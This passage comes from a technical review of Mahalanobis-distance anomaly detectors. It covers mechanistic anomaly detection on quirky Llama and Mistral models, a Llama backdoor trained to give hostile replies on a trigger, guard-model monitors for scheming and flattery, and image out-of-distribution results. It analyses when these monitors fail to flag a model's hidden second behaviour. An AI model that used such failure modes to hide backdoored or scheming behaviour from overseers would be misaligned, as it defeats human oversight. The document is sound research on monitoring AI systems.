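| Modular addition | 1.000 | 0.964 | 0.867 | 1.000 |
| Population | 1.000 | 0.491 | 0.504 | 0.621 |
| Hemisphere | 0.988 | 0.517 | 0.513 | 0.616 |
| Sentiment | 0.687 | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.503 |
| Natural language inference | 0.568 | 0.532 | 0.525 | 0.531 |
| SciQ | 0.595 | 0.365 | 0.419 | 0.517 |

On the five arithmetic data sets, the score works about as well as it did on Mistral. On the other five, the combined score has an average AUROC of 0.489, slightly worse than guessing. Layer 10, the paper's best layer for this detector, does somewhat better on population and hemisphere, but an AUROC of 0.62 is still weak, and picking that layer required labelled anomalies.

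The choice of detector doesn't explain the drop. EleutherAI found that all of its methods did poorly on Llama's non-arithmetic data sets, so if another method had scored best on Mistral, it would have done about as poorly on Llama.

### Three data sets with little to detect

Some of the drop happened because the team kept the version of each model with the lowest validation loss (its error on questions held out of training). During fine-tuning, the models often learned to answer questions correctly before they learned to answer differently for Bob. If the validation loss started to rise before a model learned Bob's rule, the team kept a version that had barely learned it.

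To check for this, EleutherAI computed a quirkiness coefficient from the model's loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to an answer. The coefficient is the smaller of two differences:

- with Alice's name in the prompt, the loss on Bob's answers minus the loss on Alice's
- with Bob's name in the prompt, the loss on Alice's answers minus the loss on Bob's

A negative coefficient means that for at least one character, the model favours the other character's answers on average. For Llama, the coefficient was negative on natural language inference, SciQ and hemisphere. Johnston and colleagues name the same three in their results, but their section on fine-tuning leaves out natural language inference.

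The 2025 paper defines quirkiness as the average of the two differences, which can be positive even when the minimum is negative. Suppose the correct answer to a question is "true" and Bob's answer is "false". The model gives "true" a probability of 0.9 when the prompt names Alice and 0.6 when it names Bob. The first difference is log(0.9/0.1), or 2.20, and the second is log(0.4/0.6), or −0.41. The minimum is negative because the model still gives the correct answer the higher probability when the prompt names Bob. The average is positive, at 0.90, because changing the name from Alice to Bob raises the probability of "false" from 0.1 to 0.4. So a negative coefficient shows that the model has not fully adopted both roles, but the name may still affect its answers.

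A detector can't distinguish the two characters' prompts if the model processes both in the same way, so the scores of 0.517 on hemisphere and 0.532 on natural language inference are weak evidence about how well the detector finds anomalies.

On the nine data sets with combined results for both models, the average falls from 0.871 on Mistral to 0.712 on Llama. The three data sets where Llama had not learned both roles account for about 52% of that fall, the population data set for 36%, and the sentiment data set for 10%.

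The three doubtful data sets also lower Llama's published average of 0.741. That figure is the mean of all ten Llama results in the table, despite the 2025 paper's exclusion rule. Without them, the average would be 0.857. On the six remaining data sets where Llama and Mistral can be compared, Llama averages 0.833 and Mistral 0.948, so there is still a real gap to explain.

### Label shift in SciQ and population

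The AUROC of 0.365 on SciQ needs a second explanation, because it is too far below 0.5 to be chance. With 200 prompts from each character, for example, random scores would give an AUROC with a standard deviation of only about 0.03. Llama's activations must differ between Alice's and Bob's prompts, but in a way that tends to give Bob's lower anomaly scores than Alice's.

The score probably fell for the same reason as on Mistral, because the answers flipped from nearly all "true" in the trusted data to nearly all "false" in the test data. The flip probably comes from how Mallen and colleagues measured difficulty. They used the average loss of the Pythia family of language models, after showing each model five worked examples. If those models tended to say yes, questions whose correct answer was yes would have had a low loss and counted as easy.

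In SciQ, Bob accepts an answer if it appears in the accompanying passage, so when he disagrees with Alice on a hard question, he usually says "true". If Bob's name in the prompt makes Llama even slightly more likely to answer "true", its activations may move back towards those of the trusted questions.

The Gaussian model used earlier to calculate which shifts the score can detect shows how small this movement could be. Suppose the change from easy to hard questions shifts normal activations by 20 standard deviations, in a space of 4,096 dimensions with equal variance in every direction. If Bob's prompts then lie just 1.24 standard deviations closer to the trusted mean along the same line, the AUROC is 0.365. (This is an illustration, since nobody has measured these shifts on Llama, and differences between the names themselves could also contribute.)

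Llama did learn to answer differently for Bob on the population data set, so that result is a real failure, but it has the same complication. Each question is whether a city has more than 30,000 inhabitants, and smaller cities count as harder, so the correct answer is always yes in the easiest quarter and always no in the hardest. Mallen and colleagues left the data set out of their anomaly detection results because its easy questions all had the same answer.

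Bob says yes if the city is in one of the ten most populous countries. For a small town in India, Alice should say no and Bob should say yes. Yes is also the answer to every trusted question, which could make Bob's prompts look more normal, as in SciQ.

But label shift can't be the whole explanation for population, because the same shift occurred with Mistral and the score still detected Bob's prompts perfectly. It could matter for Llama if the two ways of answering were less distinct in that model. Suppose again that the harmless shift is 20 standard deviations, and that Bob's prompts move 1 standard deviation back towards the trusted mean and 20 in a perpendicular direction. The AUROC is 0.994. If the perpendicular movement is only 6 standard deviations, the AUROC falls to 0.491, which happens to be Llama's actual result. Without the harmless shift, this smaller anomaly would give an AUROC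 of 0.61.

So the same change in answers could barely hurt detection on one model and hide the signal on the other. To test this, one could select new population questions so that both answers appear in both the trusted and test sets, then refit the detector. The published experiments don't include this test.

### Sentiment, the cleanest failure

Neither problem applies to Sentiment, where Llama learned to answer differently for Bob and the balance of answers did not change drastically between easy and hard reviews. Yet the combined AUROC was 0.541, and the average layer did no better. The model's internals did differ between the two ways of answering, since EleutherAI got substantially better results with detectors based on the estimated effects of internal components.

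The sentiment result is therefore the best evidence that a model can have a second way of answering that the distance on activations misses. It is weaker evidence that Llama and Mistral differ, because anomalies in sentiment were already hard to detect on Mistral. The population data set shows a much larger difference between the models, but it has the label shift, so no single data set shows both a clean failure on Llama and a clear success on Mistral.

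### Does weaker quirkiness explain it?

EleutherAI first looked at how strongly each model had learned its two roles. On the non-arithmetic data sets, Llama was clearly less quirky than Mistral, mainly because it was less confident in its answers. It also leaned more towards the truth. Llama gave more weight to Alice's answers when the prompt named Bob than to Bob's answers when the prompt named Alice, and this imbalance was larger than Mistral's.

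Longer training would probably not have helped, because the team had already chosen the version of each model with the lowest validation loss. Llama had a lower validation loss than Mistral on most data sets. Mistral was more often confidently wrong on the non-arithmetic questions.

Quirkiness and AUROC were significantly correlated across Llama's data sets, and more weakly correlated for Mistral. This fits the idea that a barely learned behaviour has little effect on the activations. However, Llama's data sets largely form two groups, with more confident answers and higher AUROCs on the arithmetic ones than on the rest. Any other property that separates arithmetic from the rest would also correlate with detection, including the type of question or the kind of mistake Bob makes.

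High quirkiness is neither sufficient nor always necessary for the detector to work. Johnston and colleagues note that detection is poor on sentiment despite high quirkiness, but very good on modular addition with Mistral, where quirkiness is low.

An experiment with a backdoor gives better evidence that the strength of a behaviour matters, because it follows the same model through training. Keenan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to give a hostile reply whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt, and tested a Mahalanobis detector at three points:

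| Training examples seen | Triggered prompts with the hostile reply | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 48% | 0.790 |
| 2,048 | 88% | 0.943 |
| 4,096 | 99% | 0.973 |

As the model learned the behaviour more thoroughly, its activations on successful triggers became easier to tell from normal ones. The improvement doesn't come simply from the backdoor failing less often, because the evaluation included only triggered prompts that did produce the hostile reply.

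The same could be true of the quirky models. One could test this by saving several checkpoints of Llama during its training on sentiment, then checking whether AUROC rises with quirkiness. This would hold the task fixed, unlike the comparison across data sets.

### The separation ratio

A second explanation looks at the activations instead of the answers. If Alice's and Bob's prompts produce nearly the same activations on average, a distance from Alice's mean will have trouble telling them apart. EleutherAI measured this at each layer with the separation ratio, mentioned earlier, which as a formula is

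S = |μ_Alice − μ_Bob|² / Tr(Σ)

Σ is the covariance matrix of both groups of test prompts together. Its trace, Tr(Σ), is the sum of its diagonal entries, which equals the total variance. If the means are 2 apart and the total variance is 100, the ratio is 2²/100 = 0.04.

Llama's ratios were lower than Mistral's. The AUROC of the Mahalanobis score followed an S-shaped curve when plotted against the ratio. Johnston and colleagues report that no detector did well when the ratio was below 0.01 and that few did badly when it was above 0.1. The notable exceptions were the Mistral layers discussed earlier, where detection was fairly good despite low ratios, and SciQ, where it was poor even at high ratios.

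We would expect label shift to produce exceptions like SciQ. The ratio measures how far apart Alice's and Bob's test prompts are, but not which group is closer to the trusted data. If Bob's prompts are closer, a larger separation can push the AUROC further below 0.5.

The relationship explains less than its strength suggests. The ratio and the Mahalanobis score both depend on the distance between groups of activations, so we would expect them to be related. The result shows that the two kinds of prompt produced activations that were closer together in Llama, but not why.

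There is little evidence that Llama's less confident outputs caused the score to fall. EleutherAI had expected this explanation to hold, because if switching from Alice to Bob changed the final answer only slightly, it might also change the activations only slightly. But when the team applied the same separation measure to the model's outputs, output separation accounted for only 9% of the variation in activation separation. A model's answers can therefore change clearly while its activations separate little, or the reverse.

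### How the observed limits compare with theory

The limits of 0.01 and 0.1 come from a plot of experimental results. We can check them by calculating the AUROC at each ratio under the Gaussian model. Suppose Alice's and Bob's activations have 4,096 dimensions, as in both Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, with a variance of 1 in every direction within each group. Suppose also that the trusted data have the same distribution as Alice's test prompts, and let λ be the squared distance between Alice's mean and Bob's.

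Pooling two groups of equal size adds λ/4 to the total variance, because each group's mean lies half the distance from the overall mean. The separation ratio is therefore

S = λ / (d + λ/4)

Solving for λ gives

λ = Sd / (1 − S/4)

The AUROC then follows from the approximation derived earlier, Φ(λ / (2√(d + λ))):

| Separation ratio | Distance between means, in standard deviations | Predicted AUROC |
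|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2.0 | 0.51 |
| 0.01 | 6.4 | 0.63 |
| 0.03 | 11.1 | 0.83 |
| 0.05 | 14.4 | 0.94 |
| 0.1 | 20.5 | 0.999 |

The prediction matches the observed limits well. The score should be weak below 0.01 and nearly perfect above 0.1, with most of the rise in between.

The match is partly luck, however, because real activations vary more in some directions than in others, and a few directions can account for most of the total variance in the ratio. Suppose one direction has a variance of 4,096 and the other 4,095 directions each have a variance of 1. Two groups whose means are 20 apart have a separation ratio of 0.048, regardless of the direction of the difference. The AUROC is 0.999 if the difference is along a low-variance direction, where it equals 20 standard deviations, but 0.50 if it is along the high-variance direction, where it is less than a third of a standard deviation.

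The AUROC also depends on the number of directions in which the activations vary. If they varied equally in 100 directions and not at all in the rest, a ratio of 0.1 would give an AUROC of only 0.69. The limits of 0.01 and 0.1 would therefore probably be different for models of other sizes or models whose activations are distributed differently. The calculation also assumes that the covariance matrix is known exactly and that the test questions are no harder than the trusted ones. Neither assumption holds in the quirky-model experiments.

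A defender couldn't use the ratio as a warning in any case, because computing it requires labelled anomalous prompts. Quirkiness wouldn't work as a warning either, since measuring it requires knowing the name that triggers Bob's rule and the answers the rule gives.

EleutherAI found one related quantity that can be measured without labelled anomalies, the total variance of the model's outputs. It accounted for about 21% of the variation in separation across models and data sets, which is too little for a defender to predict whether the detector will work on a new model.

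### Are more capable models harder to monitor?

The most worrying explanation is that anomalies were harder to detect in Llama because it is more capable. If so, the score would get worse on the models for which people most need it. Johnston and colleagues suggest that training on more text might have this effect, but they add that the difference may just be specific to this pair of models.

Capability might have this effect because a model that knows the right answer could compute it for both characters and make only a small change at the end for Bob. Llama tends to lean towards the truth in Bob's prompts, which would fit this explanation. But the explanation also seems to predict that the score would do poorly on arithmetic, where it worked almost perfectly on Llama.

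Comparing two models can't show whether capability explains the difference in results. Llama and Mistral also come from different companies and have different training data and vocabularies, any of which could be responsible. Even if none of these differences, including capability, had a systematic effect, the score would still work better on one model by chance, and half the time that would be the less capable one. The number of data sets adds little evidence, because the differences that remain after removing the empty failures come almost entirely from the population and sentiment data sets.

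A better test would compare models of several sizes from one family, all trained in the same way. Mallen and colleagues came close in their original experiments, which covered eight models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, six of them from the Pythia family. They saw no significant variation in AUROC between models. However, their detector used probe outputs and could exploit the name "Bob". It was also near-perfect on most data sets, so a trend would have been hard to see.

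Earlier work at Anthropic found that detection improved with model size. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) fitted a detector to activations from ordinary requests for help, then tested whether it could flag prompts meant to elicit harmful replies, taken from a separate data set. Their models ranged from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and the best AUROC, about 0.85, came from the middle layers of the largest model.

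The score was a variant of the Mahalanobis distance. It subtracts the squared diagonal distance, which ignores correlations, from the full squared distance. This emphasises unusual combinations of coordinates over coordinates that are unusual on their own.

Labelled anomalies improved the results, as larger models did. When Bai and colleagues gave the detector ten examples of harmful prompts, even the smallest model reached 0.86, slightly better than a model 4,000 times larger without examples.

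This result doesn't contradict the one on Llama, because the tasks are different. A harmful request differs from an ordinary one in its text, and a larger model may represent that difference more clearly. Quirky models receive the same kinds of question from both characters, so the anomaly lies in how the model arrives at its answer. Greater capability could make the first kind of anomaly easier to detect and the second kind harder.

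More recent evidence also suggests that larger models are easier to monitor, though again not for quirky behaviour. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) covers guard models, which are language models trained to classify conversations as safe or unsafe. The researchers added the Mahalanobis distance of the guard model's own activations to its safety score, then tested the combination on seven kinds of misbehaviour absent from the training data, such as scheming and extreme flattery.

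The experiments used three sizes each of Qwen2.5 (1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters) and Gemma 2 (2, 9 and 27 billion). With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary safe conversations, the combined monitors caught more misbehaviour as the models grew. Comparing sizes within a family avoids many of the differences involved in comparing Llama with Mistral. But the guard models alone also improved with size, so the trend does not show that Mahalanobis distance itself works better on larger models.

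The backdoor experiment shows that the score can work on activations from Llama 3.1 8B. The score reached an AUROC of 0.973 once the model had learned the backdoor well, and 1.000 on four of the five arithmetic data sets with the quirky versions of the model. The failures on sentiment and population therefore also depend on the task and what the model learned from it.

### EleutherAI's decision to stop

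EleutherAI called the results discouraging. Where detection failed, Llama was less quirky than Mistral, but the team still considered it clearly quirky. It concluded that a model could develop practically important anomalous behaviour that these methods would not reliably detect. The team decided to deprioritise mechanistic anomaly detection, but said it might return to it if it found a compelling and significantly new approach.

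A single clean case like sentiment is enough to show that such failures are possible, but the results are much weaker evidence of how common they are. Of the five non-arithmetic data sets, three came from models that had not fully learned both roles, and a fourth had an extreme change in answers between the trusted and test questions. The description "still clearly quirky" matches sentiment and population but is hard to reconcile with the negative coefficients on the other three.

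Repeating the population and sentiment tests on newer models would help, especially with balanced answers and several model sizes from one family, but nobody appears to have published this. The closest work is a small 2026 experiment in which Keenan and colleagues tested the original quirky models with their own method, based on how changes to the weights affect the loss. The method separated Alice's prompts from Bob's perfectly. But they tested only addition, with questions no harder than those used in training, and the Mahalanobis distance had already reached an AUROC of 1.000 on addition with Llama.

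## How do a model's training and feature geometry affect the score?

Llama and Mistral differ in so many ways that we can't tell from their results which difference mattered. Researchers have also run the Mahalanobis score on dozens of image classifiers, using the same normal images and the same anomalies for each. These anomalies are out-of-distribution images rather than unusual ways of reaching an answer, so the results are more relevant to the distance itself than to mechanistic anomaly detection. Most of this work uses activations from the last layer before the classifier's output, called features.

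### One mean per class

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the class-based version described earlier, which most image researchers use. With μ_c as the mean of class c and Σ as the covariance matrix that all classes share, the anomaly score is

score(x) = min over c of (x − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ_c)

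Sharing one covariance matrix across classes makes estimation much easier. ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, has about 1,300 training images per class, barely more than the 1,024 feature coordinates of some models.

Lee and colleagues also had a theoretical reason for this form. Multiplying out the distance to class c gives

xᵀΣ⁻¹x − 2μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹x + μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c

When all classes share a covariance matrix, the quadratic term in the squared Mahalanobis distance is the same for every class. The nearest class therefore depends only on the other terms, which are linear in the feature vector x. A classifier's last layer also compares linear functions of the features, so it could be making the same decisions as a Gaussian model with a shared covariance matrix. Lee and colleagues suggested that the features might follow such a model. In their tests, assigning each image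 to the nearest class mean was about as accurate as using the classifier.

However, the anomaly score also includes the first term, which doesn't affect the choice of class. This fits Kamoi and Kobayashi's finding that most of the signal lies in directions of little use for classification. Their version with a single mean for all classes did as well as the class-based one in the test described earlier and was competitive in most other settings. With a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, for example, it detected house numbers with an AUROC of 97.4%, compared with 97.1% for the class-based version. The quirky-model experiments use this simpler version because their trusted prompts have no class labels.

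Some of the high figures from this period depend on extra tuning. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data and images of house numbers as the anomalies, Lee and colleagues raised the class-based score's AUROC from 93.9% to 99.1% by slightly altering each input before scoring and combining layers with learned weights. On CIFAR-100, Kamoi and Kobayashi found that both versions of the score fell from about 98% to between 68% and 75% when the tuned detectors were tested on kinds of anomaly not used in tuning.

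### Why a more accurate classifier gave a worse detector

Müller and Hein tested the Mahalanobis score on two ImageNet classifiers. SwinV2-B gets 87.1% of ImageNet images right, and a vision transformer (ViT) trained with a recipe called augreg gets 84.5%. The anomalies came from NINCO, a set of images checked to contain none of ImageNet's classes. The score had an FPR95 of 58.2% on SwinV2-B and 31.3% on the ViT, so it missed nearly twice as many anomalies on the more accurate model.

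They traced the difference to the lengths of the feature vectors, which vary far more on SwinV2-B than they would under its fitted Gaussians. A vector drawn from a Gaussian with 1,024 independent coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance 1, has an average length of 32, with a standard deviation of only about 0.7.

Even modest variation in feature length can dominate the score. In the same 1,024-dimensional example, D² averages 1,024 with a standard deviation of 45. Making a vector 10% longer raises its D² by 21%, or about 215, which is nearly five standard deviations. An ordinary image with slightly long features would therefore look extremely anomalous, and slightly short features would hide an anomaly.

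In the test mentioned earlier, Müller and Hein rescaled the features of the NINCO images. When they doubled the features, the score detected every anomaly. When they halved the features or multiplied them by zero, which moves every anomaly to the origin, the score detected none.

The detector can accept the origin as normal because normal images are themselves far from their class means. If D² is typically about 1,024 for a normal image, the detector will accept any point with a smaller D² from some class mean, including points where normal features never occur. The result for SwinV2-B implies that the origin is one of these points.

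But Müller and Hein found that, across a range of models, natural out-of-distribution images often had longer features than ImageNet images, so short features are not a general mark of anomalies. Short features were more typical of synthetic images, and on SwinV2-B the FPR95 was at least 10% for 10 of 17 synthetic image types.

The assumption of a shared covariance matrix also failed. Müller and Hein compared each class's variance with the shared variance, averaged over all directions. The typical difference was about 50% for SwinV2-B and 22% for the ViT. When classes differ this much, the detector's false alarms fall mostly on the classes with more spread. With the threshold set to reject 5% of normal images, the images rejected for SwinV2-B came from only 634 of the 1,000 classes. A random 5% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images would come from about 920 classes.

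### Scaling every feature vector to length one

Müller and Hein's remedy, Mahalanobis++, divides every feature vector by its length, both when fitting the detector and when scoring new images, so only the vector's direction affects the score. Because this normalization is nonlinear, it can change how images rank by score.

On SwinV2-B, this lowered the FPR95 on NINCO from 58.2% to 31.3%, which happens to be the ViT's original figure. The score also passed all 17 tests with synthetic images. The table gives FPR95 averaged over five sets of out-of-distribution images for some of the 44 classifiers:

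| Classifier | Accuracy | Plain score | Length one |
|---|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 87.1% | 41.6% | 26.7% |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 87.6% | 25.0% | 21.0% |
| EVA02-L | 90.1% | 19.7% | 17.7% |
| ResNet50, contrastive training | 78.7% | 95.5% | 44.5% |
| ResNet50, standard training | 80.9% | 49.5% | 52.0% |
| ViT-B, augreg | 84.5% | 25.7% | 28.3% |
| ViT-L, augreg | 85.8% | 21.0% | 23.9% |
| Average of all 44 | 84.4% | 42.5% | 34.9% |

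Scaling improved detection on 41 of the 44 classifiers. The other three, listed last in the table, each lost less than 3 percentage points. Müller and Hein explain the two augreg results by showing that these models' features already vary little in length. Leaving out the one extreme case, the ResNet50 with contrastive training, only reduces the average improvement from 7.6 to 6.6 points.

With this remedy, the detector cannot detect anomalies that change only the length of the feature vector. This rarely mattered in these tests, but the only anomalies they included were unfamiliar images.

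### Relative Mahalanobis distance and fine-tuning

The relative distance of Ren and colleagues, introduced earlier, deals with a different problem, the noise from directions that carry no information about the anomaly. As a formula, it is

relative distance to class c = (x − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ_c) − (x − μ₀)ᵀ Σ₀⁻¹ (x − μ₀)

Here μ₀ and Σ₀ are the mean and covariance matrix of all the training data, regardless of class. If every class has the same mean along a direction, that direction's contribution cancels out, because its variance within classes equals its overall variance. Apart from a constant, subtracting the distances compares the likelihood of x under a class with its likelihood under all the training data.

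A model that has only had general pre-training should have many such directions, because its features represent all sorts of properties unrelated to the classes in question. Ren and colleagues conjecture that fine-tuning a model to tell those classes apart removes most of them, leaving little to cancel. Their AUROCs before and after fine-tuning mostly fit this:

| Model and test | Plain, before | Relative, before | Plain, after | Relative, after |
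|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | 67.2% | 79.9% | 94.4% | 93.1% |
| ViT, CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | 84.9% | 89.7% | 99.9% | 98.8% |
| BERT, user requests (CLINC) | 75.5% | 92.0% | 97.9% | 97.6% |
| BERT, genomic sequences | 48.5% | 60.4% | 55.9% | 72.0% |

In the first three tests, fine-tuning improved the plain score so much that it overtook the relative one. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) reported an AUROC of 96% on the first of these tests, using the plain score on a fine-tuned ViT. The previous best was 85%.

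In the genomic test, by contrast, the plain score's AUROC rose to 77.5% while BERT was still learning the task, then fell to 55.9% by the end of fine-tuning. A smaller network trained from scratch followed the same pattern, with AUROC falling from 66.2% to 53.1% late in training even as test accuracy rose from 82.2% to 85.7%. The relative score instead improved along with accuracy and then levelled off. Further training can therefore worsen the plain score even while it improves the model's performance on its task.

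Janiak and colleagues compared the two scores on 22 vision models, with ImageNet as the normal data. Five of the models had never been fine-tuned on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Averaging the published results within each group gives the plain score an FPR95 of 48.1% on those five models and 38.9% on the other 17. The relative score averages 39.0% and 38.3%, so it largely makes up for the missing fine-tuning, but not on every model. On DINOv2, one of the five, the plain score was clearly better, at 33.8% against 41.4%.

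### Pre-training data and training recipes

Pre-training on more varied data usually helped too. In Müller and Hein's results, the plain score's average FPR95 on ConvNeXtV2-B was 46.3% when the model was trained only on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and 25.0% when it was first trained on a larger collection with about 21,000 classes. Janiak and colleagues found a similar but smaller drop for a ViT, from 45.7% to 35.7%. Müller and Hein (2024) had earlier concluded, in *How to train your ViT for OOD Detection*, that the exact type of pre-training strongly affects which detection method works.

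The clearest evidence on fine-tuning comes from two ViTs with the same architecture and pre-trained weights. Both were fine-tuned on ImageNet, one with the augreg recipe and the other with augreg2, which uses a different learning rate and alters the training images differently. Their accuracies are similar, at 84.5% and 85.1%, but the plain score's average FPR95 is 25.7% on the first and 54.2% on the second.

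One of these models is much worse for the detector, though you couldn't tell from their accuracies. Scaling the features to length one gives 28.3% and 38.2%, which closes about two thirds of the gap, so differences in feature length caused much of it. The difference between Llama and Mistral is also less surprising after this comparison. If changing the training recipe can double the share of missed anomalies on one architecture, two language models from different companies could easily differ as much without either being more capable.

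### Two measures of feature geometry

Janiak and colleagues looked for properties of the normal data that would predict how well the score works on a given model, and settled on the product of two numbers.

One is the local intrinsic dimension, m, which estimates how many directions the data vary in around a typical point. A curved sheet in a room occupies three dimensions, but around any point on it the data vary in only two. The estimate uses the distances r₁ to r_k from a point to its k nearest neighbours:

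m = −1 / (average of log(r_j / r_k) over j = 1, …, k)

If the neighbours fill m dimensions evenly, the number within distance r grows as rᵐ, so r_j is about r_k (j/k)^(1/m). The average of log(j/k) approaches −1 as k grows, which makes the average in the formula about −1/m. Janiak and colleagues set k to 50 and average m over the data set.

The other number is the slope s of the within-class spectrum, which measures how quickly the variance falls from one direction to the next. It is the slope of a straight line fitted to the logarithms of the within-class covariance matrix's eigenvalues, sorted from largest to smallest. If each eigenvalue is 1% smaller than the one before, s is about −0.01, and over 768 directions the largest variance is about 2,200 times the smallest.

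Across models, a lower product m|s| was associated with a lower FPR95, for both the plain score and its variants. Janiak and colleagues explain this as a trade-off in which the fewer local directions the features vary in, the more compact the classes must be for good detection.

The product is more convincing as a correlate of detection performance than as a cause. An invertible linear map can give the features any slope without changing any Mahalanobis distance, as long as the detector is refit. A steep slope therefore can't harm detection by itself. It more likely accompanies some other effect of training, such as heavy tails, that a linear map does not remove.

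### An adjustable scaling

Since length normalisation helps most models and slightly harms a few, Janiak and colleagues made it adjustable. Their scaling by a power of the length, mentioned earlier, replaces each feature vector z with

z / ‖z‖^β

where ‖z‖ is the length of z and β is a number chosen for each model. The length becomes ‖z‖^(1−β). Take two vectors of lengths 4 and 16. With β = 0 they keep these lengths, and with β = 1 both have length 1, as in Mahalanobis++. With β = 0.5 the lengths become 2 and 4, so the difference shrinks without disappearing. A negative β exaggerates the difference, and a β above 1 reverses it, making the longer vector the shorter one.

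The best β varied widely between models and kinds of anomaly, so a defender needs a way to choose it without seeing anomalies. Janiak and colleagues compute m|s| on held-out normal images for values of β between −2 and 2, and plot the result against β. They choose the β at the peak for most models, where the curve rises and then falls, and at the lowest point for some, where it falls and then rises.

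This rule is hard to justify from the comparison across models. There a low product went with good detection, yet within most models the rule picks the β with a high one. The paper acknowledges that the two relationships need not match. It offers a theory based on how much the scores of normal images vary, but a formula fitted to each model separately tracked that variation only moderately, with a median rank correlation of 0.54. The case for the rule therefore rests mainly on its results. The main table covers 12 models and gives FPR95 averaged over five sets of anomalies:

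| | Unscaled (β = 0) | Length one (β = 1) | β chosen from normal data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain score, average of 12 models | 37.2% | 36.0% | 35.3% |
| Relative score, average of 12 models | 37.2% | 36.1% | 35.8% |
| Plain score, CLIP model | 33.5% | 27.8% | 26.4% |
| Plain score, ViT-B with augreg | 35.7% | 38.7% | 35.8% |
| Plain score, ViT-L with augreg | 25.3% | 28.2% | 25.3% |

(The CLIP model first learned to match images with captions, then trained on about 12,000 classes and finally on ImageNet's 1,000.)

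The chosen β beats a fixed length of one by only 0.7 percentage points on average. It helps most on models like the two augreg ViTs, where normalising to length one does harm and the rule for choosing β avoids nearly all of that harm. In the wider set of 21 models, however, the rule did worse than both fixed choices on EVA02-L, with an FPR95 of 40.2% compared with 37.0% unscaled and 37.8% at length one. For most purposes, trying length one first would be simpler and lose little.

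### Does fine-tuning help or hurt on text?

The evidence on language models is mixed. Ren and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to sort user requests by intent, which made it a much better basis for the plain score. *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* (2021) likewise reported state-of-the-art results for dialogue systems from fine-tuning a transformer and then applying the Mahalanobis distance. It also found that having less training data hurt the class-based version more than the version with one overall mean.

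*Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (2023) found, by contrast, that distance-based detection got worse as fine-tuning went on, under every training objective tested, even though classification accuracy improved. In one test, the out-of-distribution texts came from RTE, a data set about whether one sentence follows from another. The pre-trained model caught all of them, for an FPR95 of 0%, while the best fine-tuned model had an FPR95 of 24.8%.

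The two sets of results probably differ because they involve different kinds of anomalies. An unsupported request to a dialogue system resembles the supported ones in style and vocabulary and differs mainly in what the user wants, which fine-tuning on intents trains the model to represent. RTE is a different kind of text altogether, so a pre-trained model's general features can distinguish it. Fine-tuning may discard those features because the task doesn't require them. *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features* (2023) gives this explanation in its title.

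Neither result predicts how fine-tuning affects the score on quirky models, because fine-tuning creates the anomalous behaviour in those models. In the text studies, fine-tuning teaches the model to classify normal data, and the anomalies come from elsewhere.

### What carries over to language-model activations

Researchers have tested the class-based and relative scores on text mainly with encoders such as BERT and RoBERTa, which are far smaller than Llama 3.1 8B and were trained to classify text rather than generate it. EleutherAI has also tried a simplified relative score on the quirky models, and Keenan and colleagues tested Mahalanobis++ on language-model backdoors. But Müller and Hein measured feature length only in image classifiers, and Janiak and colleagues tested their geometry measures and adjustable scaling only on vision models.

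Length normalisation is worth trying on Llama and Mistral because both models already do something similar. Before each attention or feed-forward block, they divide the residual-stream vector by a number proportional to its length, then multiply each coordinate by a learned weight. If none of the weights is zero, this multiplication is an invertible linear map, so it doesn't change the Mahalanobis distance. Scaling residual-stream activations to length one before fitting the detector therefore gives the same scores as fitting it to the next block's actual input, apart from the effect of a tiny constant added for numerical stability. Without this scaling, the score also depends on the length of the residual-stream vector, which is not part of the next block's input.

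A defender could check whether activation length is likely to be a problem without any examples of anomalies. They could fit a Gaussian to trusted activations, sample vectors from it, and compare their lengths with those of held-out trusted activations. If the held-out lengths vary much more than the sampled ones, and the scores of held-out inputs rise with length, the model resembles SwinV2-B more than the augreg ViT.

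## Do other features or scoring rules do better on the same tests?

EleutherAI and Johnston and colleagues tried larger changes to the detector on the quirky models than scaling activations to length one. They replaced the distance formula, the features they applied it to, or both. Few alternatives beat the plain Mahalanobis distance, and the only one that clearly did had access to the whole test batch.

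### Other rules for the same activations

The local outlier factor compares how densely the trusted data surround a new activation with how densely they surround its nearest neighbours. If the nearest trusted activations are 8 away on average, but only 2 away from their own neighbours, the factor is about 4. A typical normal activation has a factor near 1. This rule can flag an activation in the empty gap between two clusters, where the Mahalanobis distance may be especially low.

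Johnston and colleagues report average AUROCs on Mistral of 0.846 for the local outlier factor and 0.816 for the distance. On Llama the averages are 0.762 and 0.741. Neither lead is convincing. EleutherAI's earlier average for the distance on Mistral was 0.871, and in those results the distance did better on eight of the nine data sets. On Llama, the whole lead comes from SciQ, where the local outlier factor scored 0.572 and the distance 0.365. Without SciQ, both average 0.783. Llama had not learned both roles on SciQ, so a result closer to 0.5 there is not evidence of better detection.

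Another rule subtracts the diagonal squared distance from the full one. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* uses this variant, which Johnston and colleagues call the simplified relative Mahalanobis distance. In the two-dimensional example with a correlation of 0.9, the point (2, 2) scores 4.2 − 8 = −3.8 and the point (1, −1) scores 20 − 2 = 18. The diagonal distance plays the same role as the background distance of Ren and colleagues, but doesn't require trusted data sorted into classes. However, the subtraction discards information. If the coordinates are uncorrelated, the two distances are equal and every input scores 0.

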